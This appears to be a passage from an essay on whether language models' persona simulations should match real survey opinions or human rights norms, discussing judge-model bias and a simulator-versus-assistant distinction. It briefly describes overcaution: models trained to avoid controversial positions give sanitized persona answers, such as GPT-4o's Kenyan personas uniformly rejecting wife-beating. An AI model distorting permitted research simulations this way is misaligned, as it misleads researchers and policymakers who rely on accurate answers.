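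The researchers' examples support this conclusion better than their percentages do. GPT-3.5 was the closest to WEIRD countries, yet it had more violations than BLOOM under all three regional charters. GPT-4 had the fewest under every charter, but it was also one of the judges. Some of the judgments are also doubtful. For example, the judges counted GPT-4's answer that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running as a violation, although reporting an abuse is different from approving of it. In a check of 150 answers, the judges agreed with the researchers' final decisions 91% of the time.

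A persona has to be able to express views that its user rejects, because the user may need to know about them. GPT-4o's Kenyan personas all answered that wife-beating is never justified, but many Kenyans in the World Values Survey did not. A ministry planning a campaign against domestic violence might conclude from the personas that there was nobody to persuade, and women at risk would be harmed as a result.

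There are also good reasons to limit such simulations. A model asked for a traditional man's opinion may produce a stereotype harsher than the views of real traditional men, and readers may take the stereotype as evidence of what those men think. A long speech defending wife-beating can also do more harm than an estimate of how many people accept it, and is less useful to a ministry. Simulating an identifiable person could also reveal or invent that person's religion or politics. Kutzner and colleagues would allow such a simulation only with the person's consent and data.

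Much of the disagreement disappears if we distinguish a simulator from an assistant. Zhou and colleagues tested models without personas, which is closer to the assistant's job. If a woman asks a chatbot whether her husband may beat her, the chatbot should say no, whatever the average answer in her country. If a researcher asks how people in that country would answer, an accurate simulator should report that some would say yes. That report can be accurate even though human rights limit what a government may do with it.

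The same model often serves as both an assistant and a survey simulator, and training it for one job can make it worse at the other. Zhou and colleagues suggest training models to follow written human rights principles, though they expect this to resolve the conflict only partly. Such training could improve an assistant while making its personas less accurate. Rothschild and colleagues describe a similar problem, saying that public models do poorly on emotionally charged topics because developers have trained them to avoid controversial positions. Developers could offer researchers a separate simulator, or researchers could ask the assistant to estimate the share of people who hold a view instead of answering as one of them.
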